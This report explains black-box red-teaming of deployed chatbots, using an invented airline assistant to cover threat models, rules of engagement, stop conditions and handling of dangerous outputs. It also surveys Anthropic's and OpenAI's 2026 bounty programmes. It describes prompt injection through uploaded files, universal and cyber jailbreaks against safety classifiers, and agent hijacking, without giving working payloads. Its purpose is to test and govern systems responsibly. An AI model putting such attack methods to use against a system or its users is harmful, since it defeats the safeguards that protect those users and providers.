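# Black-box red-teaming of deployed language models: rules, reconnaissance and threat models

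## What it means to test a deployed language model from outside

Red-teaming means attacking a plan or system to find its weaknesses before an opponent does. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the name to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which red pieces stood for the enemy. American Cold War simulations used red for the Soviet Union, and computer security later borrowed the term for teams who imitate an intruder. AI developers now red-team language models, the systems behind chatbots.

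Black-box red-teaming requires only the access a customer has. The tester enters text or uploads files and reads the responses, but cannot see the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) or the provider's code or logs.

### The parts of the service

Customers rarely interact with a model directly. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes et al., 2025) describes most AI systems as one or more models inside many layers of ordinary software, and points out that attackers target the weakest part.

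The running example in this report is an invented airline with a customer assistant on its website. The airline pays a commercial provider for access to the provider's language model through an API (an interface by which one program calls another), and its own engineers wrote the software around the model. The assistant answers questions about baggage and refunds, looks up bookings for customers who have logged in, and accepts uploaded receipts from people claiming expenses after a cancelled flight. Every reply therefore depends on both companies' systems, and a tester who has the airline's permission does not automatically have the provider's.

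| Part | In the airline's assistant | What a customer can observe |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The commercial model that writes the replies | The replies; perhaps a product name, seldom the exact version |
| System instructions | Text that the airline puts before every conversation: tone, refund policy, topics to avoid | Their effect on the replies, normally not the text |
| Filters | Separate software that checks messages and replies for banned content | A missing or substituted reply, often with no sign of the cause |
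| Retrieval | A search of the airline's policy pages, whose results go to the model with the question | Quotations or links, if the assistant displays them |
| Tools | Functions that read a booking or open a claim | The result, such as a departure time, but not the permissions behind it |
| Account rules | Login, limits on use, suspension for misuse | The published terms, and any limit the customer runs into |

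The same reply can have several causes. Suppose the assistant declines to discuss another passenger's booking. The model may have refused on its own, the system instructions may forbid the subject, a filter may have caught the name, or the booking tool may lack permission to fetch the record. The customer sees the same reply in all four cases. The difference matters because a permission check in the booking tool holds whatever the model writes, whereas an instruction protects the passenger only as long as the model follows it. Published documents give little help in identifying the cause. According to *Blueprints of Trust* (2025), most system cards (developers' public reports on a model's capabilities, tests and safeguards) concentrate on the model and leave out access control, logging and rate limits.

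The target of a test is all of these parts together, in one particular state. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) write the system's response to a prompt P as R = L(P; φ), where φ is the configuration, which includes the system instructions, the setting that controls randomness and the maximum length of a reply. If the airline rewrites its instructions, φ changes, and earlier findings describe a different target from the one now deployed.

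### Access, adversary and permission

In black-box testing, the tester uses the customer's interface and sees only inputs and outputs. A grey-box tester also has some internal information, such as the system instructions, and a white-box tester has full access to weights, code or configuration. The term can cause confusion because engineers also call neural networks in general "black boxes", since their internals seldom reveal why they gave a particular answer. In that sense, the model is a black box even to a white-box tester. Black-box access is the easiest to arrange and matches what most misusers have, although some researchers argue that it cannot support a rigorous audit.

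A threat model specifies who might cause harm, with what access and resources, how, and to what effect. Chouldechova and colleagues give a formal version for jailbreaks, which are inputs by which a user gets a model to produce what its provider has told it to refuse. Their threat model is a triple M = (s, 𝒟, 𝒞). The function s defines success by returning 1 if a response to a given request counts as undesirable and 0 otherwise. 𝒟 is a probability distribution over the harmful requests that matter, and 𝒞 is the set of conditions, which covers the attacker's constraints, resources and information.

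For the airline, one threat model might involve a stranger who knows a passenger's surname and wants the itinerary. Here s returns 1 when a reply discloses any detail of someone else's journey. 𝒟 covers what such a stranger would ask for, and 𝒞 allows one ordinary account, one afternoon and no knowledge of the system instructions. A tester who uses a leaked copy of those instructions violates 𝒞, so the result applies to a different adversary.

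Rules of engagement are the written permissions and limits that the parties agree before a test, including who may stop it. The US standards institute NIST publishes a template for them. According to Sinha and colleagues, in cybersecurity the testers and the host organisation write the rules together. The rules cover the threat model, the legal position, red lines to prevent accidental damage, and what happens to the findings, including when the testers may publish them. The scope lists the systems and data a tester may access and the methods they may use. The airline might include its assistant and two test accounts in the scope, but exclude the payment system and all real passengers' data.

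### Neighbouring kinds of test

A benchmark puts a fixed set of questions to every model and scores the answers in the same way. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes benchmark datasets, which test factual accuracy or task performance, from red-teaming datasets, which contain prompts written to provoke failure. A red team can turn its prompts into a benchmark by saving them and rerunning them on later models. The 22 practitioners interviewed for the paper also disagreed about what red-teaming is, framing it as open exploration or as a classification task depending on their discipline. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), by Microsoft's red team, distinguishes the two by what they test, since safety benchmarks test only the model while red-teaming emulates real attacks on end-to-end systems.

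In a penetration test, security specialists try to break into a computer system and list the holes they find. A red team starts from a particular adversary and asks what that adversary would do. The airline's penetration tester looks for a flaw in the login server, while its red team, imitating the stranger with the surname, may find that polite conversation is enough and leave the server alone. Much of what is called AI red-teaming doesn't start from an adversary. An explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) reports experts' view that attacking a model through prompts alone is closer to software stress testing. That seems right when the testers have no particular adversary in mind.

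In field tests and beta releases, real people use the system without trying to break it. In a review of a workshop on AI testing, CSET (2025) recommends them as a supplement because they show a red team how people actually behave. From a beta release, the airline would learn that customers upload blurred photographs and restaurant menus instead of receipts, which it would not have learned from an attacker's plan.

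Official definitions do not settle what counts as red teaming. *AI Red Teaming*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, reserves the term for evaluation by third parties, which would exclude Microsoft's own team.

### Six exercises and 104 papers

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) documents how loosely the term "red-teaming" has been used. It compares six exercises that their organisers had described publicly: Microsoft's on Bing Chat, OpenAI's on GPT-4, DeepMind's on Gopher, Anthropic's on two versions of Claude, and a public event at the hacker conference DEF CON. It also surveys 104 research papers.

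The six exercises differed in almost all the conditions that affect results. Crowdworkers and conference visitors had roughly 30 to 50 minutes per task and reached the models only through an API. Two other exercises ran for six or seven months before release. Some experts received versions without safety guardrails, and teams that used one language model to attack another usually needed the full parameters. With only short sessions, some testers kept returning to the same risk area because harmful outputs came easily there, so harder areas may have gone untested. Organisers published examples of harmful behaviour from only three of the six exercises. All six found problematic behaviour, but none led to a decision to withhold the model.

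Some papers assumed an adversary who can only type prompts, while others assumed one who can poison the training data or run an unprotected copy of the model. Of the 104 papers, 69 dealt only with harms whose definition people dispute, such as hate speech, and 19 only with harms that the reviewers considered unacceptable in any context, such as leaks of private data. Feffer and colleagues concluded that red-teaming was useful as a broad heading for many activities, but that presenting it as an answer to every risk came close to "security theater".

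Reviews from 2025 and 2026 do not find the practice much more uniform. Participants in CSET's workshop acknowledged that no best practices existed, and *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) says the discipline lacks a coherent theoretical foundation. The largest of the later reviews, *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026), covers 228 exercises and methods, 190 of them automated, and compares the instructions organisers gave testers. These varied along thirteen dimensions, from length to the definition of harm, so two exercises testing the same system for the same class of harm might have almost nothing in common.

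Red-teaming does have some common practices. Instructions for human testers usually open with an objective and often include rules of engagement. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers and found that 53 reused an existing list of risks. But only five developed their own definition of harmfulness, and 23 gave none, so this uniformity comes more from borrowing than from agreement. The reviews rest largely on published work, and companies disclose little of what they do internally. The 2024 review and the 2026 review of instructions also share three authors, so the continuity between them partly reflects the views of one group. Wan and colleagues are a separate group.

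### What a result proves

According to CSET, red-teaming can prove that a weakness exists but cannot guarantee that there are none. A successful attack shows that a failure was reachable in that configuration and at that time. If the test was black-box, it also shows that the failure was reachable with only a customer's access, whereas an attack that needs the weights may be out of reach for every real adversary of the airline. A successful attack doesn't establish how much harm would follow. Sinha and colleagues pass on the criticism that jailbreak research often ignores whether a web search would have produced the same material.

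Deciding whether an attack succeeded takes judgement. Wan and colleagues attacked two older open models with one method and scored the same outputs with eight commonly used automated evaluators. The measured success rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, while a human annotator's labels gave 4.2% and 5.0% for the two models. The evaluators also disagreed about which model was more vulnerable, with one pointing to the first model and another to the second. The latter evaluator's result was partly due to error, since it flagged 34 replies that the annotator had not counted as harmful, and 32 of them were apparently refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons. The human labels came from one person, so they are a reference point rather than a definitive answer. Still, a client who reads that an attack succeeded should ask who or what made that judgement.

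A failed attack proves much less than a successful one. Language models answer with some randomness, so if an attack works on 1% of independent tries, the chance of no success in 100 tries is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Over 300 tries, it falls to about 5%. This calculation applies only to repeated tries of the same attack, so it gives no information about attacks nobody tried.

Testers' instructions, in turn, affect which attacks they think of. In a simulation, Feffer and colleagues kept the attacking model and method fixed, varied only the written instructions, and ran 22,500 attacks on five open models. On the largest target, 13.9% of attacks succeeded when the instructions named physical harm in general, but only about 5% did when they named a narrower harm, apparently because the explicit wording set off refusals. Across the experiment, changing the kind of harm under test typically changed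 the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, nearly as much as changing the target model (1.31). The testers were language models and one automated judge scored the attacks, so the figures may not apply to human testers. Feffer and colleagues conclude that an exercise cannot certify the absence of harms that its instructions never asked anyone to look for, and this conclusion does not depend on the exact figures.

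### The order of work

A tester completes five steps before active testing: getting authorisation, doing passive reconnaissance, observing the target in ordinary use, building a threat model, and revising it. Active testing means sending adversarial prompts or other inputs meant to make the target fail.

Authorisation has to come first because the later steps can breach a contract or a law. In their own study, Feffer and colleagues asked several companies for permission to test closed models, received no answer, and left those systems alone. Passive reconnaissance means gathering public information without touching the target. For the airline, this information is its privacy notice, its help pages and the model provider's documentation. The tester then uses the assistant as a customer would, with a test booking and a genuine receipt, and notes what it can do. These steps provide the evidence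 needed to write a threat model that includes the booking tool and the upload button. The tester revises the threat model whenever new information arrives, such as word from the airline's engineers that the assistant can also issue vouchers.

Published AI work seldom describes these stages. Sinha and colleagues charted the stages that earlier reviewers had found in 99 papers on AI red-teaming and 69 on cybersecurity red-teaming. None of the AI papers reported a pre-engagement stage, where the parties agree the terms, but practitioners may still go through one. *Organization Matters* (2025), an interview study, describes red teams who negotiate their plans with developers and clients, although the stages vary between organisations.

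The order comes from network security, where the steps are easier to tell apart. *Impacts and Risk of Generative AI Technology on Cyber Defense* (2023) distinguishes passive reconnaissance, which involves minimal direct contact with the target, from active reconnaissance, or scanning, which interacts with it directly. Scanning thousands of ports on a server produces traffic that no ordinary visitor would, so the server's owner can usually recognise it.

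A customer might ask an airline's chatbot to check her mother's flight as well as her own. A tester can type the same sentence into the same text box to find out whether the chatbot checks permissions, and if it gives him the mother's itinerary, he has found a failure without using any trick. Chouldechova and colleagues define a jailbreak attack as a transformation of a harmful request, which may leave the request unchanged. Observation and attack therefore differ in the tester's purpose, which the wording of a message does not reliably reveal and the provider's logs do not record. An automated system may be using those logs to decide whether to suspend the account. Rules of engagement for a chatbot therefore need limits that both sides can check, such as named test accounts, a list of permitted subjects and a cap on the number of messages. They also need an instruction for a tester who comes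 across another passenger's data while asking about baggage.

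## A rules-of-engagement document, clause by clause

NIST published its template for rules of engagement in September 2008, as a three-page appendix to *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008), a guide for US federal agencies. The guide says that the rules authorise a test team to carry out defined activities without asking for further permission. Like an ordinary assessment plan, the rules cover scope, logistics and data handling, but they also permit acts that the organisation's policies normally prohibit, such as attacking its systems.

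The template suits computer networks, where an IP address (the number that locates a machine) is often enough to identify a target. A language model takes longer to describe, its answers vary, and its failures can include dangerous text. For these reasons, *Adversarial Evaluation Needs Rules of Engagement*, an essay from The AI Research Center, borrows the template's structure without treating it as a standard for AI. The airline can do the same for its assistant.

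### Purpose, scope and target

The template begins with the purpose of the test and the names of the parties. According to the essay, the parties should also name the decision that the results will inform and who will make it. If the airline is deciding whether to let the assistant issue vouchers, for example, the test has to include the booking and claims tools, which a test of the assistant's politeness could leave out.

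The template lists the systems in scope and, in an "exclude list", those that testers must leave alone. The exclude list might include a payroll database that the organisation cannot risk losing. For the assistant, the rules should record every part of the target and its settings, including the model's exact identifier and the version of the system instructions. A black-box tester should not see most of these details, so the airline's engineers can record them and have the airline's contact person keep the record until the testers have delivered their findings.

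Which safeguards are active matters as much as which version is tested. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) compares testing the released product with testing unreleased models, which may have no safeguards, some or nearly all of them. Only the released product fully represents the safety that users get, because policy enforcement and misuse detection may be missing before release. The disadvantage of testing after release is that users have already had access to any weaknesses the testers find.

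Scarfone and colleagues warn that some administrators tighten settings for a test and loosen them afterwards, and that others want to fix each weakness as soon as the testers find it. Both are easy with a chatbot, since an engineer can change its behaviour by editing one sentence of its instructions. The airline should therefore promise not to change the configuration during the test, or to log every change with the time. It cannot promise that the provider won't change the model, so that possibility belongs in the template's clause on assumptions.

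### Risks to passengers, bystanders and testers

Testing a live service can interrupt it, and the template has a clause for such risks and the measures against them. If the provider limits how many messages the airline's whole account can send, an automated attack program could use up the allowance and cut off real passengers. A daily cap on test messages, set well below the provider's limit, would prevent this.

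Some messages could also alarm people who do not know about the test. Scarfone and colleagues want the plan to explain how staff should handle test activity they detect, mainly so that nobody reports it to outsiders as a real breach. Such a clause is particularly useful for an airline, because a tester who types a threat against a flight could set off a police response. The rules should forbid threats that mention a real flight, airport or person.

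Testers may be harmed by the work. Ahmad and colleagues note that thinking like an adversary and reading harmful content can make people less productive or injure them psychologically, and that the concern is greatest for members of marginalised groups. They recommend mental health resources, fair pay and informed consent. All four authors describe their own company's practice, and they give no figures on how often testers are harmed or how well these measures work. Still, the measures cost little compared with the rest of a test. The airline's rules could list the kinds of abuse testers might encounter and let anyone drop a subject without giving a reason.

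### People, schedule and accounts

The template requires every tester's name and a table of contacts that includes managers and the security incident response team. For a language model, the parties also have to ask who can recognise a failure. A security specialist may not notice that the assistant has misstated the refund rules, because the wrong answer is as fluent as the right one, so the airline should add someone who handles refunds. According to Ahmad and colleagues, judging an output will require more knowledge as models become more capable.

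Network testers often schedule intrusive work for the evening, when an outage would affect fewer people. The airline may prefer a low message cap and testing during office hours, when someone who can switch off the claims tool is at work. Senior managers can approve the test without telling engineers the dates, so that they don't prepare the assistant for it. Scarfone and colleagues call this covert testing, and it still requires management's full knowledge and permission.

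Network testers list the IP addresses of their machines so that administrators can tell the test from a real attack, and administrators sometimes set the monitoring software to ignore those addresses. Named test accounts serve the same purpose for a chatbot. But if the airline exempts those accounts from misuse detection, it changes the system being tested, since a real attacker would face suspension. Both the rules and the testers' report should state whether the exemption applies.

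### Allowed acts, forbidden acts and stop conditions

Scarfone and colleagues want the plan to state prohibited activities unambiguously. The core clauses for the airline could read as follows.

| Subject | Testers may | Testers may not | Testers stop when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bookings data | Log in as test customer A and ask, in any wording, for the invented booking of test customer B | Enter a real passenger's name or booking reference, or guess references | A reply contains a booking detail that belongs to neither A nor B |
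| Uploads | Upload invented receipts from an agreed set, some with harmless text addressed to the model | Upload malicious software or any real person's documents | A test claim reaches the live payment queue or a member of the claims staff |
| Upstream model provider | Send messages through the airline's assistant, within the daily cap and on subjects that the provider has accepted in writing | Call the provider's API directly, use the airline's access key, or probe the provider's network or other customers | The provider sends a warning or restricts the airline's account, or a reply seems to contain another customer's data |

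The bookings clause lets the testers imitate the stranger who wants a passenger's itinerary, with test customer B as the passenger. It forbids guessing booking references because a guessed one could belong to a real person.

The uploads clause covers prompt injection, in which a model wrongly treats text from a third party, such as a web page or file, as instructions. The planted text should ask for something harmless and visible, so the tester can see whether the model obeyed. Uploads also involve a connected tool, because the assistant can open a claim. Under a comparable provision for networks in the NIST template, the parties agree whether testers may create or modify files and what must happen to those files afterwards. The airline likewise has to decide who deletes the test claims.

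### Why the airline cannot sign for the provider

Every message to the assistant passes through the airline's software, and the provider's computers then process it. The airline can permit attacks on its own website and bookings because it controls them. Its contract with the provider lets it use the model on certain terms, and it cannot give the testers more rights than the contract gives it.

Scarfone and colleagues addressed this problem before language models became commercial products. They write that if some of an organisation's systems are on a third party's network, the network's owner usually has to consent in writing too, and they describe a similar situation for machines that several organisations share. The provider's service resembles such a machine, because other companies depend on it and have not agreed to any test. Scarfone and colleagues also note that testing over someone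 else's network can look malicious to that network's security staff and may violate its policies. The airline risks the provider suspending its account, which would stop the assistant working for everybody.

The provider can consent by signing the airline's rules, sending a separate letter, or publishing terms that already allow customers to test their own applications. Some providers also give outsiders standing permission through public bounty programmes. In each case, the airline's lawyers should check which subjects and methods the consent covers. Permission to test an application for leaks of booking data may not cover requests for instructions for a weapon, even through the same text box.

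### Halting and restarting

The template's incident clause gives the criteria for halting, a list of people to call, and a procedure for resuming. Scarfone and colleagues use the example of testers who find traces of a real intruder. If the document doesn't say whether they should stop, when they may resume, and who decides, the decision falls to whoever is running the test at that moment.

In the airline's test, any tester should be able to halt the work alone, but only someone outside the test team should be able to restart it. The airline's data protection officer could decide whether to restart testing that involves bookings, the head of claims could decide for uploads, and the provider could decide for its own service. Scarfone and colleagues observe that organisations often suspend only the activities that involve the affected systems, so the airline's testers could continue with receipts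 while staff investigate a stray booking detail. The conditions also have to cover a test that reaches systems outside its scope, as some AI evaluations did in the summer of 2026.

Language models can generate fictitious details, so if the assistant produces a name, a flight number and a seat, the tester cannot tell whether they come from a real booking. Looking the passenger up would make a possible breach worse. The stop condition should therefore apply as soon as a reply appears to contain someone's data, and the airline's staff should compare the reply with the booking records.

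### Dangerous outputs and other data

Test data is sensitive even without passengers' details because it reveals weaknesses. The template covers how testers gather, store, transmit and destroy it. Scarfone and colleagues recommend recording every test with its time, tool and commands, partly so that testers can answer accusations that they caused a fault. For a chatbot, the record should contain the whole conversation rather than a screenshot of the last reply, because an earlier message may have produced the failure.

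If the assistant writes usable instructions for a crime, the testers need enough of the reply to prove the failure, but each copy can help somebody commit that crime. Ahmad and colleagues call this an information hazard. They also apply the term to attack techniques, since a previously unknown jailbreak can help people misuse a model, and they recommend strict access controls and responsible disclosure. The airline's rules could require testers to stop once they have confirmed such a reply, put it in a restricted store, and refer to it in the main report by number. Testers should not ask follow-up questions to see how complete the instructions become.

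Many testers use another language model to score replies. If that model belongs to an outside company, scoring sends the harmful text, and possibly a passenger's data, to a party that hasn't signed the agreement. The rules should name the scoring tools as well as the attack tools, and set a date for deleting the data. Some organisations do not let outside testers keep access to the data after the final report.

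### Reports, signatures and privilege

The template sets the minimum content and frequency of reports. OpenAI's testers commonly record the prompt, the reply, the category of harm, a risk level, and the reasons for choosing that level. Because a model's answers vary, the airline should also require testers to report the number of tries. From "the assistant disclosed the booking in 3 of 60 conversations", engineers can see how often the failure occurred.

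Retesting after a repair needs the same care, because a rare failure can fail to appear in a few tries even if the repair did nothing. For an attack that had worked on 5% of independent tries, the rules could require 60 retests, so that an ineffective repair would have only about a 5% chance of passing them all. Ahmad and colleagues caution that findings describe one point in time, so the airline should run the tests again after any substantial change to the assistant.

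At a minimum, the test team's leader and the organisation's senior management sign the template's last page. Deviating from the rules later requires permission from a signatory or the person in command, normally in writing. The airline's version also needs the provider's signature or a reference to the provider's written consent.

Lawyers may want to keep the report out of a future lawsuit. *Applying legal privilege protection for red teaming, assessing generative AI systems*, by Eichen, Leong and Chuks-Okeke, explains how attorney-client privilege might apply under US federal law. Most courts ask whether the main purpose of a communication was legal advice or business. After a data breach, the retailer Target ran separate legal and business investigations, and the court protected the legal one. A company could divide its red-teaming in the same way, although no court had ruled directly on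 the question when the paper was written. Privilege would not protect the underlying facts, and the company can lose it by showing the report to outsiders who do not share its legal interest. This creates a conflict for the airline because its provider may need the report to repair the model. The parties should agree on who receives which findings before the testing produces any.

### What NIST told the red teamers in its ARIA pilot

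NIST has since run its own red-teaming exercise on AI applications. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot in which five organisations submitted seven applications. Each application discussed television series without spoilers, planned meals around a diet, or helped with travel. NIST tested them with scripted prompts, red teamers, and field testers who used them in realistic settings.

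According to *Adversarial Evaluation Needs Rules of Engagement*, 51 red teamers took part in the exercise between December 2024 and January 2025. They received its goals, definitions and examples of prohibited information, randomised scenarios, and questionnaires to complete after each task. NIST's Research Protections Office reviewed the red-teaming protocol separately from the other two protocols.

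NIST (2025) prints the instructions given to testers, who were to reveal vulnerabilities and make the guardrails fail. A guardrail in this exercise specified both what the application had to withhold and what it had to provide. A tester could therefore succeed by extracting a plot twist, or by getting the application to withhold harmless facts, such as which other programmes an actor had appeared in. The airline should copy this definition, because testers who counted only leaks would miss an assistant's refusal to tell passengers their own departure times.

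In these tasks, spoilers stood in for private, proprietary or dangerous information, unsuitable recipes for harms from personalisation such as bias, and invented landmarks for confident falsehoods in general. The substitutes spared testers most disturbing material and produced little that was dangerous to store, but they also limit what the results can show. Developers train models to refuse requests about weapons and probably give less attention to spoilers, so a model that reveals an ending may still protect sensitive information.

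Even with such mild material, annotators found violations hard to judge. In the set of judgements that NIST labels non-calibrated, annotators were asked 741 times whether the application had violated a guardrail, and 111 times (15%) they could not tell. These figures cover all three kinds of testing.

The report gives example risk scores for three applications, on a scale where 10 is the worst. Red teaming produced the highest score for the travel application (2.88), and field testing did for the television one (4.29). For the meal planner, scripted prompts produced a score of 6.30 and red teaming 3.39. A red team working alone would have missed the worst score in two of the three cases. But the three kinds of test used partly different questions, so some of the differences in scores may come from how risk was measured. NIST also warns against comparing the applications.

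NIST did not design the red-teaming to resemble real-world use, so the results cannot show how often ordinary users would encounter a failure. The results also do not certify any application, since NIST's *ARIA Program Overview* rules out certification as a purpose of the programme. The pilot shows that an organiser can define failure in advance and still let testers choose the prompts.

### Whether detailed rules make testers predictable

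Unlike real attackers, testers with a long list of rules may try only what the list suggests. The essay accepts that this happens when rules dictate every prompt or reward people for following a script. It argues that rules should instead specify the decision, the target, the testers' authority, the safety limits, the evidence and the route for reporting trouble, and leave testers free to try anything within those limits.

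This answer seems right about prompts. Ahmad and colleagues often give open-ended instructions when they want to discover new risks. Red-teaming of GPT-4o's speech feature revealed that the model sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked, which a script based on known failures could easily have missed. But the rules still influence testing when the prompts are open. In the simulation by Feffer and colleagues, changing only the written description of the harm changed how often attacks succeeded. The airline should therefore describe its objective broadly, as any disclosure of another customer's journey, and add examples sparingly.

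Prohibitions can leave realistic attacks untested, a drawback the essay does not discuss. The airline forbids its testers to guess booking references, but a thief might start by guessing them. If the airline wants to know whether guessing works, its engineers can reserve a block of references, fill it with invented bookings, and allow guesses inside the block. When no safe substitute exists, the testers should list the forbidden act in their report as untested.

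## Two public testing programmes: Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026

The airline can negotiate rules with the testers it chooses, but a company that invites the public has to publish one set of terms for everyone. It usually does this through a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws. Anthropic, which develops Claude, and OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT, each run several bounties with different terms.

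Anthropic's public bug bounty, under a policy dated 7 May 2026, covers flaws in the company's infrastructure and code. In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) launched a Safety Bug Bounty for abuse and safety risks, even if they are not security vulnerabilities. Both programmes cover the companies' own systems, so neither allows a stranger to attack the airline's assistant, even if the airline bought its model from Anthropic or OpenAI.

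### What Anthropic lets a tester do

Anthropic requires testers to open their accounts with an email alias from HackerOne, the platform that hosts the bounty. They must also include their HackerOne username in a header, a line of information sent with each request. Anthropic says it does this to help investigate and confirm reports. The alias and header probably also help its staff tell testers from intruders. A tester working through the airline's website could not add the header, because the airline's software sends the requests to the provider.

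Anthropic's policy allows testers to exploit a flaw only as far as they must to prove that it exists. They should avoid opening or using any data the flaw exposes, may not keep data, and must report any they see by accident. But Anthropic also requires a working proof of concept and does not pay for reports that its staff cannot reproduce. If one account could open another's stored conversations, for example, a tester could prove it without opening a real user's data by creating two accounts, writing an invented conversation in the second and opening it from the first.

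Researchers showed similar restraint in a real intrusion reported through OpenAI's security bounty. Rai, in *OpenAI tightens AI safety rules as Claude exposes flaws in its systems*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that researchers at the start-up Hacktron AI reached an employee's ChatGPT account and OpenAI's private code repository through a flaw in the software behind its community forum. They proved their access by submitting a pull request (a proposed change to the code) and did not explore sensitive information. They would probably still have broken a separate rule in Anthropic's policy, which forbids any attack that compromises an account other than the tester's own, however little the tester does there.

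Anthropic also bans social engineering, such as sending its staff deceptive emails, and denial-of-service attacks, which overload a system until it stops responding. Testers must avoid tools that generate "substantial amounts of traffic", but the policy sets no numerical limit. A program that sends thousands of prompts overnight might break this rule, so it is safer to ask Anthropic first.

### Publication and legal protection

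Anthropic says it supports researchers' right to publish, but it asks them not to tell anyone that a flaw even exists until it gives written permission. It promises to acknowledge a report within three business days and to make its best efforts to investigate promptly, but it sets no deadline for allowing publication.

Anthropic is stricter about flaws that it finds in other organisations' software. Its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (November 2026) cut the time before disclosure from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest. The new limits apply to reports made from January 2027, and according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*, they do not generally cover flaws that outsiders report to Anthropic. One of Anthropic's reasons was that when one AI model finds a flaw, another is increasingly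 likely to find it too. This seems just as true of flaws in Anthropic's own systems, so the company would have good reason to accept a deadline itself.

OpenAI's security bounty runs on Bugcrowd, a competitor of HackerOne. A 2024 version of its rules also required confidentiality until OpenAI's security team authorised release, which it aimed to do within 90 days. SecurityWeek reports that OpenAI's safety programme follows the security bounty's rules, with several additions.

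Under its safe harbour, Anthropic promises not to take legal action over research that follows the policy in good faith. The company alone decides whether a researcher has done so ("in our sole determination"), although it will generally presume good faith in anyone who follows the rules. The promise does not mention account suspension. It also cannot bind prosecutors enforcing anti-hacking law or other companies whose systems a test involves.

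HackerOne's record of Anthropic's earlier disclosure policy lists it as covered by the platform's "gold standard" safe harbour. The same field is empty for the May policy, and it is unclear whether this reflects a decision by Anthropic. The company can change its policy at any time. Flaws already reported stay under the old terms, but the policy gives no such assurance for research still in progress. Testers therefore have reason to keep a dated copy of the policy.

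OpenAI's 2024 rules authorised testing that complied with the policy and gave the policy precedence over other agreements. This matters if a company's ordinary terms of use forbid the behaviour that its bounty rewards. Anthropic's policy has no equivalent clause.

### Where Anthropic sends jailbreaks

Anthropic's public bounty excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). The earlier policy, which Anthropic closed in May, also excluded red-teaming of its models (Anthropic, 2026). A person who encounters a jailbreak can still report it to a separate email address, without payment. This doesn't clearly authorise anyone to look for jailbreaks, because the safe harbour covers research that follows the policy, and the policy describes searching for vulnerabilities in systems.

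According to the policy, the bounty excludes jailbreaks because it concentrates on infrastructure and code. There are also practical reasons to handle jailbreaks separately. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks, and that software flaws are generally easier to find and fix. A public bounty on every jailbreak could therefore attract endless claims. Proof of a serious jailbreak may also consist of dangerous text, which a company would not want on an open platform.

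Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) sets out the terms of a paid testing programme. Researchers apply, and those accepted sign a non-disclosure agreement and receive a set of harmful questions about biology. They look for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that works across many prompts, against Constitutional Classifiers, the filters Anthropic uses to block such material. Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak, depending on how detailed and accurate the model's answers are.

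Participants get free access to a version of Anthropic's most advanced public model with the same classifiers, which they may use only for authorised red-teaming. They may say that the programme exists and that they belong to it, but they need permission to disclose any jailbreak, even one that Anthropic has fixed. Anthropic may indefinitely store, share and publish the data they submit.

Anthropic (2025) said it limited an earlier round to invited researchers so that it could give them timely feedback. The size of an earlier challenge supports this reason. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports 339 participants and more than 300,000 chat interactions. Four teams shared $55,000, and only one of them passed every level with a fully universal jailbreak.

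### A scale for cyber jailbreaks

On 30 June 2026, Anthropic announced another HackerOne programme, this time for jailbreaks that unlock hacking abilities in its model Fable 5. Earlier that month, Amazon researchers had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. The US government learned of their report and imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended access for all users because it could not verify their nationality. Anthropic then found in its own tests that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities. The company argued that companies and governments needed a common way to judge how serious a jailbreak is.

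In a draft severity scale, Anthropic scores each cyber jailbreak on four questions:

- How far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have?
- How many different attack tasks does it work on?
- How little effort does it take to turn into a working attack?
- How easily can an attacker obtain the technique?

The scores combine into a level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If a jailbreak gives attackers nothing new, scoring stops at 0. Anthropic may raise the calculated level but not lower it.

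Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw would have scored as serious then, but would score 0 today because every scanner detects it. The scale therefore takes account of the complaint that jailbreak research ignores what an attacker could get elsewhere. The security researcher Chema Alonso welcomes the scale for a similar reason, observing in El lado del mal's *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework (Para Fable o "Mythos")* (2026) that many papers measure a jailbreak's impact only against lists of blocked prompts.

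Having a reporting channel does not guarantee a reply. In December 2026, iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026) reported a single researcher's claim that Anthropic had not answered emails about its models' weaknesses and that a jailbreak still worked. In its vulnerability policy, Anthropic promises to acknowledge reports within three business days, but this probably does not apply to jailbreaks sent to the other address. Anthropic had said in June that it was creating a team to monitor its key jailbreak channels around the clock.

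### The three categories at OpenAI

OpenAI's safety programme covers three kinds of risk. The first involves agents, which are models that take actions such as browsing or sending messages. The main example is a prompt injection that makes a victim's agent do something harmful or leak sensitive information. This category also includes agents that perform forbidden actions on OpenAI's website at scale, and other harmful actions if the tester can show plausible and material harm.

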